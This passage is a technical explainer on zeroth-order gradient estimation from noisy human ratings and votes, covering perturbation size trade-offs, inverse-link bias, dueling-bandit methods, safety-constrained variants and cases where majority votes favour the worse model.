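Halving μ quarters the first term and quadruples the second. *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise* (2025) reports this pattern in experiments, where noise dominated when μ was too small and smoothing bias dominated when it was too large. The sum of the first two terms is smallest when they are equal, so the best μ shrinks like n^(−1/4) and the squared error like n^(−1/2). Reducing the length of the error tenfold then takes 10,000 times as many directions, compared with 100 times for an ordinary average.

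This is too pessimistic if V is smoother than the assumption requires. Pan and colleagues split the change in V around θ into a linear part and a remainder. Any part of the remainder that is the same at θ + μu and θ − μu, including all quadratic curvature, cancels in the difference, however large it is. If the curvature varies smoothly, the bias is of order μ². *Towards Fast LLM Fine-tuning through Zeroth-Order Optimization with Projected Gradient-Aligned Perturbations* (2025) proves this for Gaussian directions, and *Cyclic Stochastic Optimization* (2017) attributes the same order to Spall's 1992 paper. The best μ then shrinks like n^(−1/6) and the squared error like n^(−2/3), so reducing the root-mean-square error tenfold takes 1,000 times as many directions.

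For a 7-point rating scale, let d = 1,000 and σ = 1.5, and choose μ so that μ‖g‖ = 0.1. A move of length μ in the best possible direction would then improve quality by about 0.1 points. The noise term equals ‖g‖² when

n = d²σ²/(2μ²‖g‖²) = 1,000² × 1.5² / (2 × 0.1²) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁸.

An estimate whose error is as long as the gradient takes 110 million directions, with two ratings each. The number is so large because the slope along a random direction in 1,000 dimensions is typically only about 1/√1,000 of the gradient's length. The two versions of the model therefore differ in quality by about 0.006 points, while the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 2.1. With perfect ratings, about 1,000 directions would be enough, so noise multiplies the requirement by more than 100,000.

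By the formula, moving three times as far cuts the number of directions needed by a factor of nine, as long as V stays roughly linear over that distance. Adjusting fewer parameters helps less than the d² factor alone would imply. Adjusting a random half of them would roughly halve the number of directions rather than quarter it, because that half would contain only about half of ‖g‖².

When noise dominates to this extent, drawing a new direction for every pair of outputs has little benefit. Collecting 1,000 independent pairs along each direction before drawing another would raise the total squared error by less than 1% for the same number of ratings. Reusing directions helps in practice because setting up a new pair of perturbed models can take more resources than generating another pair of outputs.

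Choosing the best μ requires knowing both the noise and the curvature. *Near-Oracle Robustification of Finite-Difference Stochastic Gradient Estimators via Cheap Pilot Calibration* (2026) proposes using some evaluations as a pilot to estimate them, then using the rest to estimate the gradient with the resulting μ. With enough evaluations, this is as accurate as if both quantities had been known in advance. The n^(−2/3) rate holds for both single-parameter and simultaneous perturbations, although the curvature affects them by different amounts. The pilot would be hard to run with human ratings, since it has to estimate how the curvature changes, and the ratings barely reveal even the slope.

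*A One-measurement Form of Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation* (Spall, 1997) takes a simpler rule from Spall's earlier guidelines, which is to set c near the standard deviation of the noise. Its example used c = 0.06 with a noise level of 0.01. But c is in units of the parameters and the noise is in units of the score, so the rule can only work when the two happen to have similar scales. There's no reason to expect that of a neural network's weights and a score out of seven.

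### One score or two

Flaxman and colleagues' identity gives an estimate, (d/μ)s(θ + μu)u, that needs only one score per direction. It has the same average as the two-point version but usually varies far more, because it multiplies the whole score by d/μ rather than a small difference between two scores. If scores lie between −C and C, the length of a single estimate can reach dC/μ.

Suppose the model's average score is 5 and σ is 1.5. The squared score averages about 25 + 2.25 = 27.25, and only the 2.25 comes from noise. For the same total number of ratings, the one-point estimate therefore has about twelve times the squared error of the two-point estimate. Most of the gap disappears if the developer subtracts a constant near 5 from every score, which doesn't bias the estimate because u averages zero. With an ideal constant, and ignoring curvature, the two methods have the same noise error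 per rating. So when the errors in the two scores are independent, the main benefit of using two scores is that their difference removes the model's average score without the developer having to know it.

Spall tested the one-point version on a function of five parameters whose lowest value was zero, so there was no general level to remove. With one setting of the step size, it needed about three quarters as many measurements as the two-point version for nearly the same error. With a larger step size, it should in theory have needed 41% more, and it did slightly better than that in simulation. From some starting points, it diverged while the two-point version converged. Spall attributes this to the general level and the curvature, which cancel exactly within each two-point estimate but only on average across one-point estimates.

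One-point estimates make sense when conditions change too fast for a second measurement. Flaxman and colleagues studied a setting where an adversary picks a new objective every round, and Spall had in mind control systems whose behaviour shifts between measurements. But human raters can usually judge two outputs within minutes of each other, so a slow drift in their standards affects both scores about equally and cancels in the difference.

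### Sharing the noise between the two versions

The calculation for 1,000 parameters assumed that the two scores had independent errors. Developers can reduce the variance by giving both versions the same prompt and the same rater, because the subtraction then removes the effects of the prompt's difficulty and the rater's severity. If the errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the difference falls from 2σ² to 2σ²(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75, for example, would reduce the 110 million directions to about 28 million. Each pair should still use a new prompt, so that the shared effects also vary from pair to pair.

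In a computer simulation, the two runs can share all their randomness. El Bakkali and colleagues and Kornilov and colleagues both assume this, writing each evaluation as F(θ; ξ), where ξ stands for everything random, and using the same ξ for both runs. If F is smooth in θ for each ξ, the difference between the two evaluations shrinks in proportion to μ, so dividing by μ no longer inflates the noise. Kleinman, Spall and Naiman show in *Simulation-Based Optimization with Stochastic Approximation Using Common Random Numbers* (1999) that sharing random numbers improves the best convergence rate of finite differences from k^(−1/3) to k^(−1/2) after k steps. A tenfold gain in accuracy then takes 100 times as many steps instead of 1,000.

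A human judgement can't be shared in this way, because the rater makes a new one for each output. When ten people repeated their comparisons after three days, about a third of their answers changed. Showing a rater both outputs in one sitting may remove the effect of their mood, but not the momentary error in each rating. That error stays the same size however close the two models are, so dividing by a smaller μ still amplifies it.

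Generated text has a similar problem, because its quality jumps as θ changes even though the average quality V may be smooth. Two nearly identical models that use the same random numbers will often choose the same words until a small difference in probabilities changes one word, and the answers diverge from there. If the two outputs are identical, the developer can record a difference of zero without asking anyone, which removes the rating noise for that pair. Long answers are less likely to match completely.

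This affects how much of the theory carries over to human feedback. To reach a gradient of length ε, El Bakkali and colleagues choose a perturbation size μ of about ε/(Ld), which is tiny for a large model. That is safe when both evaluations share the same noise. But when each rating has fresh errors, making the perturbation d times smaller than ε/L multiplies the number of directions needed by d², which is a million when d is 1,000.

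### Averaging over steps

An optimiser doesn't need an accurate gradient before it moves. Suppose an estimate has the right average and an expected squared error of E. If V is L-smooth, a step of ηĝ raises V on average by at least

η‖g‖² − (L/2)η²(‖g‖² + E).

The first term is the gain from moving uphill, and the second is the most that curvature can subtract from it. With the best step size, the guaranteed gain is a fraction ‖g‖²/(‖g‖² + E) of that of a step along the exact gradient. The 110 million directions in the example make E equal to ‖g‖², so using them all for one step gives half the guaranteed gain of an exact step.

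If the developer instead takes 1,000 steps with about 112,000 directions each, every step achieves only about a thousandth of an exact step's gain. Together the steps achieve almost all of it, assuming the slope stays about the same, so the same ratings produce nearly twice as much improvement. Each estimate is roughly 88 degrees from the true gradient, and about one estimate in six points downhill. The optimiser still makes progress because the errors point in different directions at each step, while the gradient's contribution adds up.

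*Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise* describes the same choice for a fixed budget, where using more directions per step reduces the variance of each estimate but leaves fewer steps. Small batches do better in the calculation here, but they require correspondingly small steps, and every update takes additional computation.

Near a stationary point the gradient shrinks but the noise remains, so with a constant step size the parameters keep moving randomly around the point. The classical remedy is to shrink the steps gradually. *Gradient Estimation with Simultaneous Perturbation and Compressive Sensing* (2015) explains that slowly decreasing steps average out the noise over time, including the random errors from moving all the parameters at once. If the steps shrink too quickly, the optimiser can stop before it reaches the point. Spall's one-measurement paper gives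 the asymptotically best schedule as a step size proportional to 1/k and a perturbation size proportional to k^(−1/6). Under this schedule the perturbation shrinks only tenfold over the first million steps, because it has to stay large enough to produce a detectable difference in the ratings.

Momentum averages successive estimates. At each step the optimiser updates a running average, m_t = βm_(t−1) + (1 − β)ĝ_t, and moves along m_t. With β = 0.99 and independent errors, the running average eventually becomes as precise as a plain average of about 200 estimates. However, the older estimates describe the slope at earlier parameters, so the model mustn't move far while they still carry weight. El Bakkali and colleagues find that, after a more accurate first estimate, momentum multiplies both the number of directions needed per step and the largest safe step size by 1 − β. Momentum can therefore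 spread the ratings over more steps, but the total number of evaluations stays the same.

Another option is to keep the updates unchanged and average the parameters they produce. If the optimiser is fluctuating around a good setting, the mean of its recent positions will usually be closer to that setting than the latest position is. Ruppert and, separately, Polyak and Juditsky developed this idea around 1990, and Spall's 1997 paper listed its value for simultaneous perturbation as an open question. Averaging works best in the last stage of training. While the model is still improving, the average includes older and worse parameters, and if a neural network has moved from one local optimum to another, the midpoint between them may be worse than either.

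## Converting votes into differences in value

Perturbation methods require a measure of how much better one version of the model is than another. Scores provide this directly, but votes have to be converted. If 70 of 100 raters prefer the perturbed model's output, the developer has to work out what difference in quality a 70% share represents. The zeroth-order policy gradient, which Zhang and Ying published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, does this by applying the inverse of the link function to the vote share. It then estimates the gradient as if raters had supplied the differences themselves.

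### From a panel's votes to a step

Zhang and Ying allow for any task that takes H steps, so an output can be a robot's route as well as a piece of text, and its quality lies between 0 and H. Write F for the link function and F⁻¹ for its inverse. Each update then works as follows:

1. Draw a random direction v of length one and set up a second model with parameters θ + μv.
2. Generate N pairs of outputs, one from each model.
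3. Ask M raters about each pair, and record the share p̂ who prefer the perturbed model's output.
4. Trim the share, raising it to a small constant Δ if it is lower and cutting it to 1 − Δ if it is higher.
5. Apply F⁻¹ to turn the share into a difference in quality.
6. Average the N differences, scale the result up to a gradient estimate, and move θ a small step along it.

The estimate in the last stage is

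ĝ = (d/μ) × [average of F⁻¹(p̂) over the N pairs] × v.

For a logistic link with γ = 1, the inverse is log(p/(1 − p)). A pair in which 70 of 100 raters prefer the perturbed output gives log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. Suppose two more pairs have shares of 45% and 52%, which convert to −0.20 and 0.08. The three differences average 0.24. With d = 100 and μ = 0.5, the estimate ĝ is about 48 times v, and a step size of 0.001 moves the parameters 0.048 in the direction v. If the average were negative, the parameters would move in the opposite direction.

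All N pairs share the same v, so a single update can only move the model forwards or backwards along one random line. Each pair also compares θ + μv with θ rather than with θ − μv. This one-sided comparison doesn't change the average of the estimate, but the curvature of V no longer cancels within each estimate.

Trimming keeps the converted difference finite when a panel is unanimous. In the theory, Δ is the smallest vote share that a quality difference of H could produce. For H = 20, Δ is about two in a billion. 100 votes out of 100 then count as a difference of 20, while 99 out of 100 count as 4.6, so one vote can more than quadruple the estimate. In their experiments, Zhang and Ying set Δ to 0.001, which caps every difference at 6.9.

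### Why a finite panel gives a biased answer

The share p̂ is right on average, but F⁻¹(p̂) isn't, because F⁻¹ is curved. Suppose the true probability is 0.7. A panel that happens to return 80% gives a difference of 1.39, which is 0.54 too high, while a panel that returns 60% gives 0.41, which is only 0.44 too low. Errors of equal size in the share don't cancel after the conversion, and the average comes out too large. For the logistic link the excess is roughly

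(2p − 1) / (2Mp(1 − p)),

or 0.0095 for p = 0.7 and M = 100, and about ten times that for M = 10. With a single rater the conversion breaks down. The share is then 0 or 1, which trimming at 0.001 turns into −6.9 or 6.9, and the average is 2.8 instead of 0.85.

Collecting more pairs doesn't remove the bias, since each pair has the same kind of error. A better formula can't remove it completely either, because the expected value of any function of M votes is a polynomial in p, and log(p/(1 − p)) isn't a polynomial. Scores avoid this problem. The difference between one rater's two scores is already unbiased, so the developer can follow the budget rule and collect one judgement on each fresh pair. With votes, the inverse link requires the developer to break that rule and put many raters on the same pair.

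The 1/M behaviour also fails near the trimming threshold, where trimming removes overcounts but leaves undercounts. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fixes this by continuing F⁻¹ beyond the threshold as a straight line instead of cutting it off. The bias is then at most a constant divided by M for every pair, whereas Zhang and Ying's bound shrinks only as √(log M/M). The constant can be very large, though. In the paper's synthetic test, quality differences cannot exceed 6.7, but the formula allows a bias of about 1,200 with 64 raters.

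Dividing by μ makes the bias matter more. Suppose the perturbation raises V by 0.006 and the converted differences are 0.0095 too high on average, an error larger than the gain. Halving μ roughly halves the gain but may leave the error unchanged. If it does, the error in the gradient estimate doubles, because the algorithm multiplies the converted differences by d/μ. Zhang and Ying identify this biased estimate as the method's main challenge in their conference slides.

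That is the worst case, and the error is smaller with a symmetric link such as the logistic one. With such a link, a panel overstates a win for the new version by as much as it overstates an equal win for the old one. Two nearly identical models win by each amount about equally often, so most of the error cancels across pairs. The remaining error shrinks along with μ, provided the model's output probabilities change smoothly. Zhang and Ying's proof bounds the size of the error in each pair, so it doesn't account for this cancellation. A developer would still need a moderate μ, because a small one amplifies the random error in votes just as it does in scores.

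### How many votes the guarantee needs

Zhang and Ying assume that V is smooth and that the slope of F⁻¹ is bounded between Δ and 1 − Δ. They set the step size in proportion to 1/d, and μ² in proportion to the larger of 1/√M and H/√(dN). If one then picks a setting of the parameters at random from the training run, its expected squared gradient length is at most of order

Hd/T + d²√(log M)/√M + Hd√d/√N.

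The first term is the usual error from optimising without gradients, and doubling the number of steps T halves it. The second comes from estimating each preference probability with M votes, and the third from judging two models by N pairs of outputs. Halving the second term takes about four times as many raters, and halving the third takes about four times as many pairs. More steps or pairs do not reduce the second term. It would not arise with plain scores, because their errors average out along with the variation between pairs.

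Theorists normally let μ shrink as training gets longer, but here that would add an error of order √(T/M), so longer training would weaken the guarantee unless M grew faster than T. Zhang and Ying's μ instead shrinks no faster than M^(−1/4), so making μ ten times smaller takes at least 10,000 times as many raters per pair. Their proof shows that the bias is too small to reverse the progress where the gradient is large, and that the model is already close to a stationary point where the gradient is small.

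Reducing the squared gradient length to ε requires a total number of votes, TMN, of order d⁸H³/ε⁵, ignoring a logarithm. For d = 100, H = 20 and ε = 0.1, with all constants dropped, that is 20,000 steps, 40 billion pairs per step and 10 billion raters per pair, or about 8 × 10²⁴ votes. Eight billion people each voting once a second would need about 32 million years to cast them. The gradient itself could still be about 0.32 long, because ε bounds its squared length.

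Some of this total comes from a loose bound in the proof rather than the problem itself. Zhang and Ying allow the gradient of the smoothed objective to differ from g by up to Lμd/2, where L is the smoothness constant of V, but averaging over a ball limits the difference to Lμ. Using the smaller bound in the same proof lowers the total to about d⁶H³/ε⁵, or 8 × 10²⁰ votes in the example.

However, the required M can be much larger than the formula implies, because the formula treats the maximum slope of F⁻¹ as a constant. For the logistic link with γ = 1, that slope is about e^H, which is nearly 500 million when H = 20. The required M grows with the square of the slope, so this multiplies it by about 10¹⁷. The required M is polynomial in H only if raters are insensitive enough to keep disagreeing about even the largest differences in quality.

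### Perturbing a block of parameters

Zhang and Ying also give a block-coordinate version. At each step it picks a random block of parameters, tosses a coin for each one to decide whether to move it up or down, as in Spall's method, and keeps the others fixed. The block moves a total distance of μ, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same. Since every parameter has the same chance of being in the block, the estimates still average to the full gradient when μ is small and the differences are accurate. The convergence rate is the same to within a constant.

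This version needs less memory, and a developer can restrict it to one layer of a network. It can also run in parallel, with separate groups of raters judging different blocks at the same time. Zhang and Ying tested this by splitting a fixed panel of 1,000 simulated raters into groups, such as five groups of 200. With more groups, training was faster at first but settled on a worse policy, because fewer raters judged each pair and the bias was larger.

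### The GridWorld experiment

Zhang and Ying tested both versions in GridWorld, a simulated 5 × 5 board. About half the squares carry a reward, which is drawn from a normal distribution and can be negative. An agent starts in the centre and makes 20 moves, each with a 40% chance of going in the opposite direction. The policy has 100 parameters, one for each of the four moves on each square. Training ran for 1,000 steps, with 1,000 pairs of routes per step and 1,000 simulated votes per pair, or a billion votes in total.

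One baseline fitted a reward model and then ran PPO. Another, DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), avoids a reward model by using a formula that links quality to the best policy, given a fixed reference policy. Online DPO replaces the reference with the current policy. Some runs used Bradley-Terry votes, and others used a Weibull link in which the order of presentation matters. The figures are the average total reward of the final policy.

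| Method | Bradley-Terry, M = 1,000 | Weibull, M = 1,000 | Weibull, smaller panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroth-order policy gradient | 1.94 | 2.13 | 2.02 |
| Block-coordinate version | 1.91 | 1.90 | 2.16 |
| Reward model with PPO | 1.80 | 1.72 | 1.63 |
| Online DPO | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| DPO | −4.13 | −4.25 | −4.22 |

The margins of error, about 0.09, come from running each finished policy 100,000 times, so they don't cover variation between training runs, which may be considerable. The block-coordinate version scored 0.26 higher with the smaller panel than with the larger one, the opposite of what the theory predicts. This difference is larger than the lead of 0.14 over PPO with Bradley-Terry votes. (Zhang and Ying give the size of the smaller panel as 100 in the text and 200 in a figure caption. Both are below H² = 400, the scale the theorem requires.) Both of their methods also fluctuated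 more during training than the baselines did, and more so with fewer raters.

The comparison with PPO isn't perfectly even either. Zhang and Ying write that all methods received the same number of human queries, but by their description the reward model used 500,000 pairs, or half as many votes. PPO also carried a penalty for moving away from its reference policy, while the new methods had none. The very low DPO result seems to come mostly from the fixed reference policy, since online DPO had an otherwise almost identical set-up and scored 1.71. DPO's formula also assumes that actions have predictable consequences, which is true when a language model adds a word to a text but not on this board.

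A billion votes is far fewer than the 8 × 10²⁴ that the theorem requires, so the method can find a good policy well before the guarantee applies. But a billion votes is still ten million per parameter, and Zhang and Ying acknowledge that the number of queries may limit the method's practicality.

Simulated raters can show that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but not whether people vote as the link function predicts, because programmers generate the simulated votes from that same function. Simulated raters also don't tire, misread the question or share a preference for long answers, and their votes are independent. If real votes on the same pair had a correlation of 0.1, a panel of 1,000 would give about as much information as ten independent raters, and the bias at p = 0.7 would be around 0.1 instead of 0.001.

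### Adding a safety constraint

A developer may want the most helpful model whose average harmlessness stays above some threshold b. Comparisons alone can't enforce a threshold because they reveal only differences between outputs. In *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Kline and Wei (2026) therefore ask raters three questions: which of two outputs is more helpful, which is more harmless, and whether a single output is harmless. They treat the last as a comparison with an imaginary output at the threshold. Each question has its own link function, and the method assumes the developer knows all three.

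The algorithm estimates the gradients of helpfulness and harmlessness by perturbation, and follows the gradient of

V_helpful + λ(V_harmless − b).

The weight λ rises while the model is below the threshold and falls while it is above. Liu, Kline and Wei prove that the average shortfall in helpfulness, relative to the best permitted model, shrinks towards zero with more steps, more raters and longer outputs. This guarantee is stronger than reaching a stationary point, but the proof covers only models that store a separate probability for every action in every state. In a simulation with 40 parameters, 16 raters per question left a markedly larger shortfall than 64 or 256. *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to networks of agents. It likewise gives separate bounds for the biases caused by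 cutting outputs short, by μ and by the finite number of votes.

The guarantee on harmlessness is also an average over training, so individual models produced during training can still be unsafe. Chen and colleagues ran the method on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and found that 43.5% of the models produced during training were below the estimated safety threshold. Their own method adds a penalty that grows without limit as the safety margin approaches zero, and keeps each step short enough to preserve at least half the margin. It also draws a new direction for every pair, because an estimate along one shared direction can be far from the true gradient no matter how many pairs the developer collects.

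None of the models in their runs violated the constraint. Helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74, while the method of Liu, Kline and Wei reached 2.94. But these runs adjusted only eight parameters, and each used about 157 million simulated votes. The theoretical guarantee doesn't explain the similar safety record in the synthetic test, because the bias bound of 1,200 is far larger than the starting margins of 0.26 to 0.52. That test must have used narrower error margins than the theorem requires.

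### When the link function is wrong

All of these methods assume the developer knows the link function. A mistake about γ alone is harmless because it multiplies every converted difference by the same factor, and adjusting the step size can correct for this, but a mistake about the function's shape can reverse the direction of a step.

Suppose quality follows the Bradley-Terry model, but a quarter of all votes flip at random, which is roughly the noise level that Im and Li cite for HH-RLHF. An overwhelmingly better output then gets only 75% of the votes, which the inverse logistic function converts to a difference of 1.1. If a perturbed model is better by 0.5 on nine prompts out of ten and worse by 5 on the tenth, its true average change is −0.05. With the flipped votes, the converted differences are about 0.25 and −1.08, which average +0.11 over the ten prompts. The optimiser would move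 towards the worse model, and adding raters would make it do so more reliably.

The Weibull runs in GridWorld don't test this kind of error, because Zhang and Ying gave their own methods the correct Weibull link. Only the baselines had the wrong link, and their scores fell only slightly, from 1.80 to 1.72 for the reward model with PPO and from 1.71 to 1.69 for online DPO. This may mean that a wrong link does little damage, or that the two links are too similar for the experiment to show a difference.

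Developers can check the link function without knowing the outputs' true quality scores, because the differences between outputs must add up. If output A beats B with 70% of the votes and B beats C with 70%, the logistic link implies a difference of 1.69 between A and C, which would give A about 84% of the votes against C. If those 70% shares already include a quarter of votes flipped at random, A would get only 74%. A couple of hundred independent votes on each of the three pairs would usually be enough to distinguish 84% from 74%. A loop of majority preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, would fail the check under any link function.

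## Following the majority without knowing how votes arise

A developer who doesn't trust any link function can still learn from votes by recording only which version won and moving the parameters towards it. This discards the size of the win but requires only that better versions win more than half of the votes, although that requirement is stronger than it sounds.

### Rankings that compete for clicks

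Yue and Joachims (2009) developed this approach for search engines in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*. People tend to click on the top results whether or not they are relevant, so click counts are a poor measure of a ranking's quality. But a search engine can mix the results of two rankings on one page and infer from the clicks which ranking the user preferred.

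Their algorithm, dueling bandit gradient descent, draws a random direction u of length one and compares the current ranking function, which has parameters θ, to a version with parameters θ + μu. If the new version wins, θ moves a short distance along u; otherwise it stays where it is. By Flaxman and colleagues' identity, the average move follows the gradient of the smoothed probability that a nearby version beats the current one. The developer never has to convert that probability into a difference in quality.

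Yue and Joachims bound the regret, which is the extra share of users who would prefer the best ranking function to the two versions shown, summed over T comparisons. It grows at most like √d·T^(3/4), so halving the bound on average regret takes 16 times as many comparisons. The proof requires V to be strictly concave, which gives it a single peak.

They tested the method on a Microsoft web-search dataset, adjusting 367 parameters over ten million comparisons. Simulated users chose between rankings with probabilities set by a logistic function of the rankings' scores on a standard 0-to-1 measure of how well the top ten results put relevant documents first. The final rankings scored between 0.589 and 0.596, compared with 0.612 for a ranking support vector machine trained on relevance labels for individual documents. The gap is small given that the new method learned from much less information,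 although every simulated user had the same taste.

Varying the number of comparisons per update from 1 to 100, with the total fixed at ten million, made almost no difference to these scores. This supports the earlier argument that an optimiser can use votes as they arrive instead of saving them for a precise test.

### Why the winning direction points uphill

Suppose votes are always right, and let v be a random direction whose entries come from a standard normal distribution. The optimiser keeps v if the perturbed model wins and reverses it if the perturbed model loses. For a small perturbation, the perturbed model wins exactly when ⟨g, v⟩ is positive, so the resulting direction always has a positive component along the gradient g. It also has a component at right angles to g, but that part averages to zero, because the mirror image of v on the other side of g is equally likely and gets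 the same vote. The average is

E[sign(⟨g, v⟩)v] = √(2/π) · g/‖g‖,

which points exactly along the gradient.

This calculation holds only if the directions are equally likely to point any way. With Spall's coin tosses and g = (3, 4), the direction (1, 1) wins and (1, −1) loses, so the optimiser uses (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Their average is (0, 1), which is still uphill but 37 degrees away from g.

Voting errors shorten the average without reversing it, as long as each vote is more likely to be right than wrong. If votes are right with probability q in every direction, the average is multiplied by 2q − 1. In practice q depends on the size of the difference. Write σ′(0) for the slope of the link function at zero, which is 1/4 for the logistic link with γ = 1. If a vote depends only on the difference in V, a small difference Δ gives the better version a win probability of about 1/2 + σ′(0)Δ, and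 a single vote then gives an average direction of

2σ′(0)μg.

The average move is proportional to the gradient, so it shrinks as the model approaches a stationary point. If the votes had no errors, the average move would have the same length however small the gradient was, and the optimiser would keep overshooting unless the developer reduced the step size.

*Dueling Convex Optimization* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2021) studies the errorless case for convex problems, where every stationary point is a best setting. Its method, as restated in *Faster Convergence with Multiway Preferences* (2023), compares θ + μu with θ − μu and takes a fixed step towards the winner. Unlike dueling bandit gradient descent, which stays put after a loss, it steps backwards. When votes are nearly even, this gives the same precision with about half as many votes.

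*Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences* (2022), by the same researchers, allows the link to be unknown. The analysis depends on how the link behaves near zero. Suppose a small quality difference Δ moves the win probability away from 50% in proportion to Δ^p. The logistic link has p = 1. Raters who barely notice small differences might have p = 3, so halving the difference divides the margin from 50% by eight. The average direction is then proportional to g‖g‖^(p−1), which still points along the gradient g but, for large p, shrinks much faster than g does.

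Their algorithm needs on the order of ε^(−4p) votes to bring V within ε of its maximum if V is smooth, and ε^(−2p) if V also curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. If V is only smooth, reducing the gap tenfold therefore takes 10,000 times as many votes for p = 1 and a trillion times as many for p = 3. The developer doesn't need a formula for the link, but does need p and a bound on how steep the link is near zero to choose the step sizes.

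### How reliable a majority is

Instead of acting on each vote, a developer can collect N votes on one perturbation and follow the majority. If the votes are independent and each is right with probability 1/2 + m, where m is small, the majority is right with probability of about

Φ(2m√N),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Small margins again require many votes:

| Chance that one vote is right | Votes for the majority to be right 95% of the time |
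|---|---|
| 60% | about 65 |
| 52.5% | about 1,080 |
| 51% | about 6,800 |
| 50.1% | about 680,000 |

The margin is roughly σ′(0) times the difference in quality, and for a small perturbation that difference is proportional to the gradient. Near a stationary point, the two versions are therefore almost equally good, and each vote is close to a coin toss. In the earlier example with 1,000 parameters, moving 0.1/‖g‖ in a random direction typically changes quality by about 0.003. Under the logistic link, the better version then gets 50.08% of the votes, and it takes about 1.1 million votes for the majority to favour it with 95% probability. When the gradient has shrunk to a tenth of its length, a perturbation of the same size needs about 110 million votes.

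The optimiser needs far less than 95% reliability at each step because errors cancel across steps. When votes are nearly even, following the majority of N votes requires about 1.57 times as many votes as moving in proportion to the winning margin, for the same precision over many steps. Neither method requires knowing how votes arise. Following the majority does keep every step the same size, and it limits any extreme error to one vote, which helps when noise is heavy-tailed.

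### Sign-SZPO

Zhang and Ying use majorities to avoid the inverse link function in their own earlier method. Sign-SZPO, which they published in the Reinforcement Learning Journal in 2026, works as follows at each step:

1. Draw a random direction v with normally distributed entries and set up a perturbed model with parameters θ + μv.
2. Generate N pairs of batches. Each pair contains D outputs from the current model and D from the perturbed one.
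3. Ask for one vote on each pair, on which batch is better on average.
4. Set ĝ = v if the perturbed model wins most of the votes, and ĝ = −v if it loses.
5. Move the parameters by αĝ, where α is the step size.

With 100 votes, a win by 51 to 49 has the same effect as a unanimous one. The theory applies the unknown link function to the difference between the two batches' average quality, and assumes that this function is smooth, treats the two sides symmetrically and has a positive slope at zero.

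### When most votes favour the worse model

Asking a rater to compare one output from each model is simpler than asking them to judge batches, but votes on single pairs can favour the wrong model.

Suppose a new version improves 60% of outputs by 3 units of quality and worsens the other 40% by 10. The average change is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.2. Under the logistic link with γ = 1, the new version wins 95.3% of votes on the improved outputs and almost none on the others. Its overall share is 0.6 × 0.953, or about 57%, so the majority prefers a version that is much worse on average. This happens because the logistic curve is flat at its ends. An output that is worse by 3 already loses 95% of votes, so making it worse by 10 instead has little effect on the result.

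Collecting more votes makes this worse. A single vote goes to the better version 43% of the time. The majority among 101 votes, each on a fresh pair, favours it only about 7% of the time, and the majority among 1,001 votes favours it less than once in 100,000 attempts. A developer who saw such consistent results would probably take them as strong evidence for the new version.

More perceptive raters don't help either. If γ is so large that raters always identify the better output, the worse version's vote share rises to 60%. If γ is 0.1, its share falls to 45% and the majority is right, because the link is then nearly linear over this range. With an exactly linear link, the average vote share depends only on the average difference, so good and bad changes offset each other in proportion to their size.

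Wang, Wang and Johansson (2025), in *Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons*, have a bound that reflects this problem. Their method takes one step per noisy comparison, and after T steps the average length of the gradient is at most of order

T^(−1/2) + σ + σ_f,

where σ and σ_f measure the noise in the gradient and in the value of the objective. More steps reduce only the first term. The bound can be pessimistic when both versions have the same symmetric errors, because single votes then still favour the better version. But the noise assumptions restrict only its variance, so they allow lopsided cases like the one above, in which the votes point the wrong way. In a simulation with a one-parameter controller and small noise, the method approached the known optimum.

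Comparing batches repairs the example by averaging quality before the vote. In a pair of batches with one improved output and one worsened output, the average difference is (3 − 10)/2 = −3.5, so the new version almost always loses. If raters judge batch averages through the same logistic link, its share changes as follows:

| Outputs per batch (D) | Share of votes for the worse version |
|---|---|
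| 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 27% |
| 10 | 21% |

As D grows, the share approaches 10%, the logistic probability for a difference of −2.2. Two outputs per batch are enough to reverse the majority here, but larger batches are needed when failures are rare. If a new version improves 99% of outputs by 1 unit and worsens the other 1% by 200, average quality falls by about 1, but the new version wins 72% of single-pair votes. The majority turns against the new version only once batches reach about 40 outputs, because most smaller batches contain no failures.

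People may not be able to judge such batches. A rater would have to read 80 answers before casting one vote, and weigh one disastrous answer against dozens of slight improvements. Zhang and Ying concede that human raters may not aggregate a large batch accurately and say that a smaller D is preferable, but they give no measurements. Batching could even increase the error. In the 60/40 example, a rater who compared batches of ten by counting which model had more of the better outputs would favour the worse version about 73% of the time. A rater who can weigh one large loss against several small gains is already judging the sizes of differences, and could instead score the answers and let the developer average the scores.

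### What the guarantee requires

Zhang and Ying define distinguishability, ε_D*, as the smallest gap in V above which votes on batches of size D reliably favour the better model. (Their definition says "largest", but any larger gap also qualifies, so they must mean "smallest".) More precisely, if two models differ in V by at least ε_D*, the better one's average margin over 50% must be at least half the margin that the link function gives for half their difference in V.

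Their own example compares a policy that always earns a reward of 1 with one that takes a sure reward of 2 with probability ε and otherwise gambles, earning 5 with probability 0.2 and nothing the rest of the time. The gamble averages 1, so the second policy averages 1 + ε. If raters always choose the higher reward, the second policy loses most votes until ε exceeds 0.375. Under the logistic link, the threshold is 0.277. Below these thresholds, the majority rejects the better policy because its average depends on rare large rewards.

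For bounded quality between 0 and H, ε_D* shrinks at least as fast as H/√D, ignoring logarithms. The theorem then bounds the expected length of the gradient, at a setting drawn at random from the training run, by a quantity of order

√(Hd/T) + μd + [δ_N + ε_D*]/μ.

Here δ_N is roughly the smallest difference in quality that N votes can detect, or √2/(σ′(0)√N) for large N. With 10,000 votes and the logistic link, it is about 0.06. Dividing by μ magnifies the differences that votes can't detect, so the choice of μ involves the same trade-off as with scores. With the best μ, the bound becomes

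√d × [√(H/T) + 1/(√σ′(0)·N^(1/4)) + √ε_D*].

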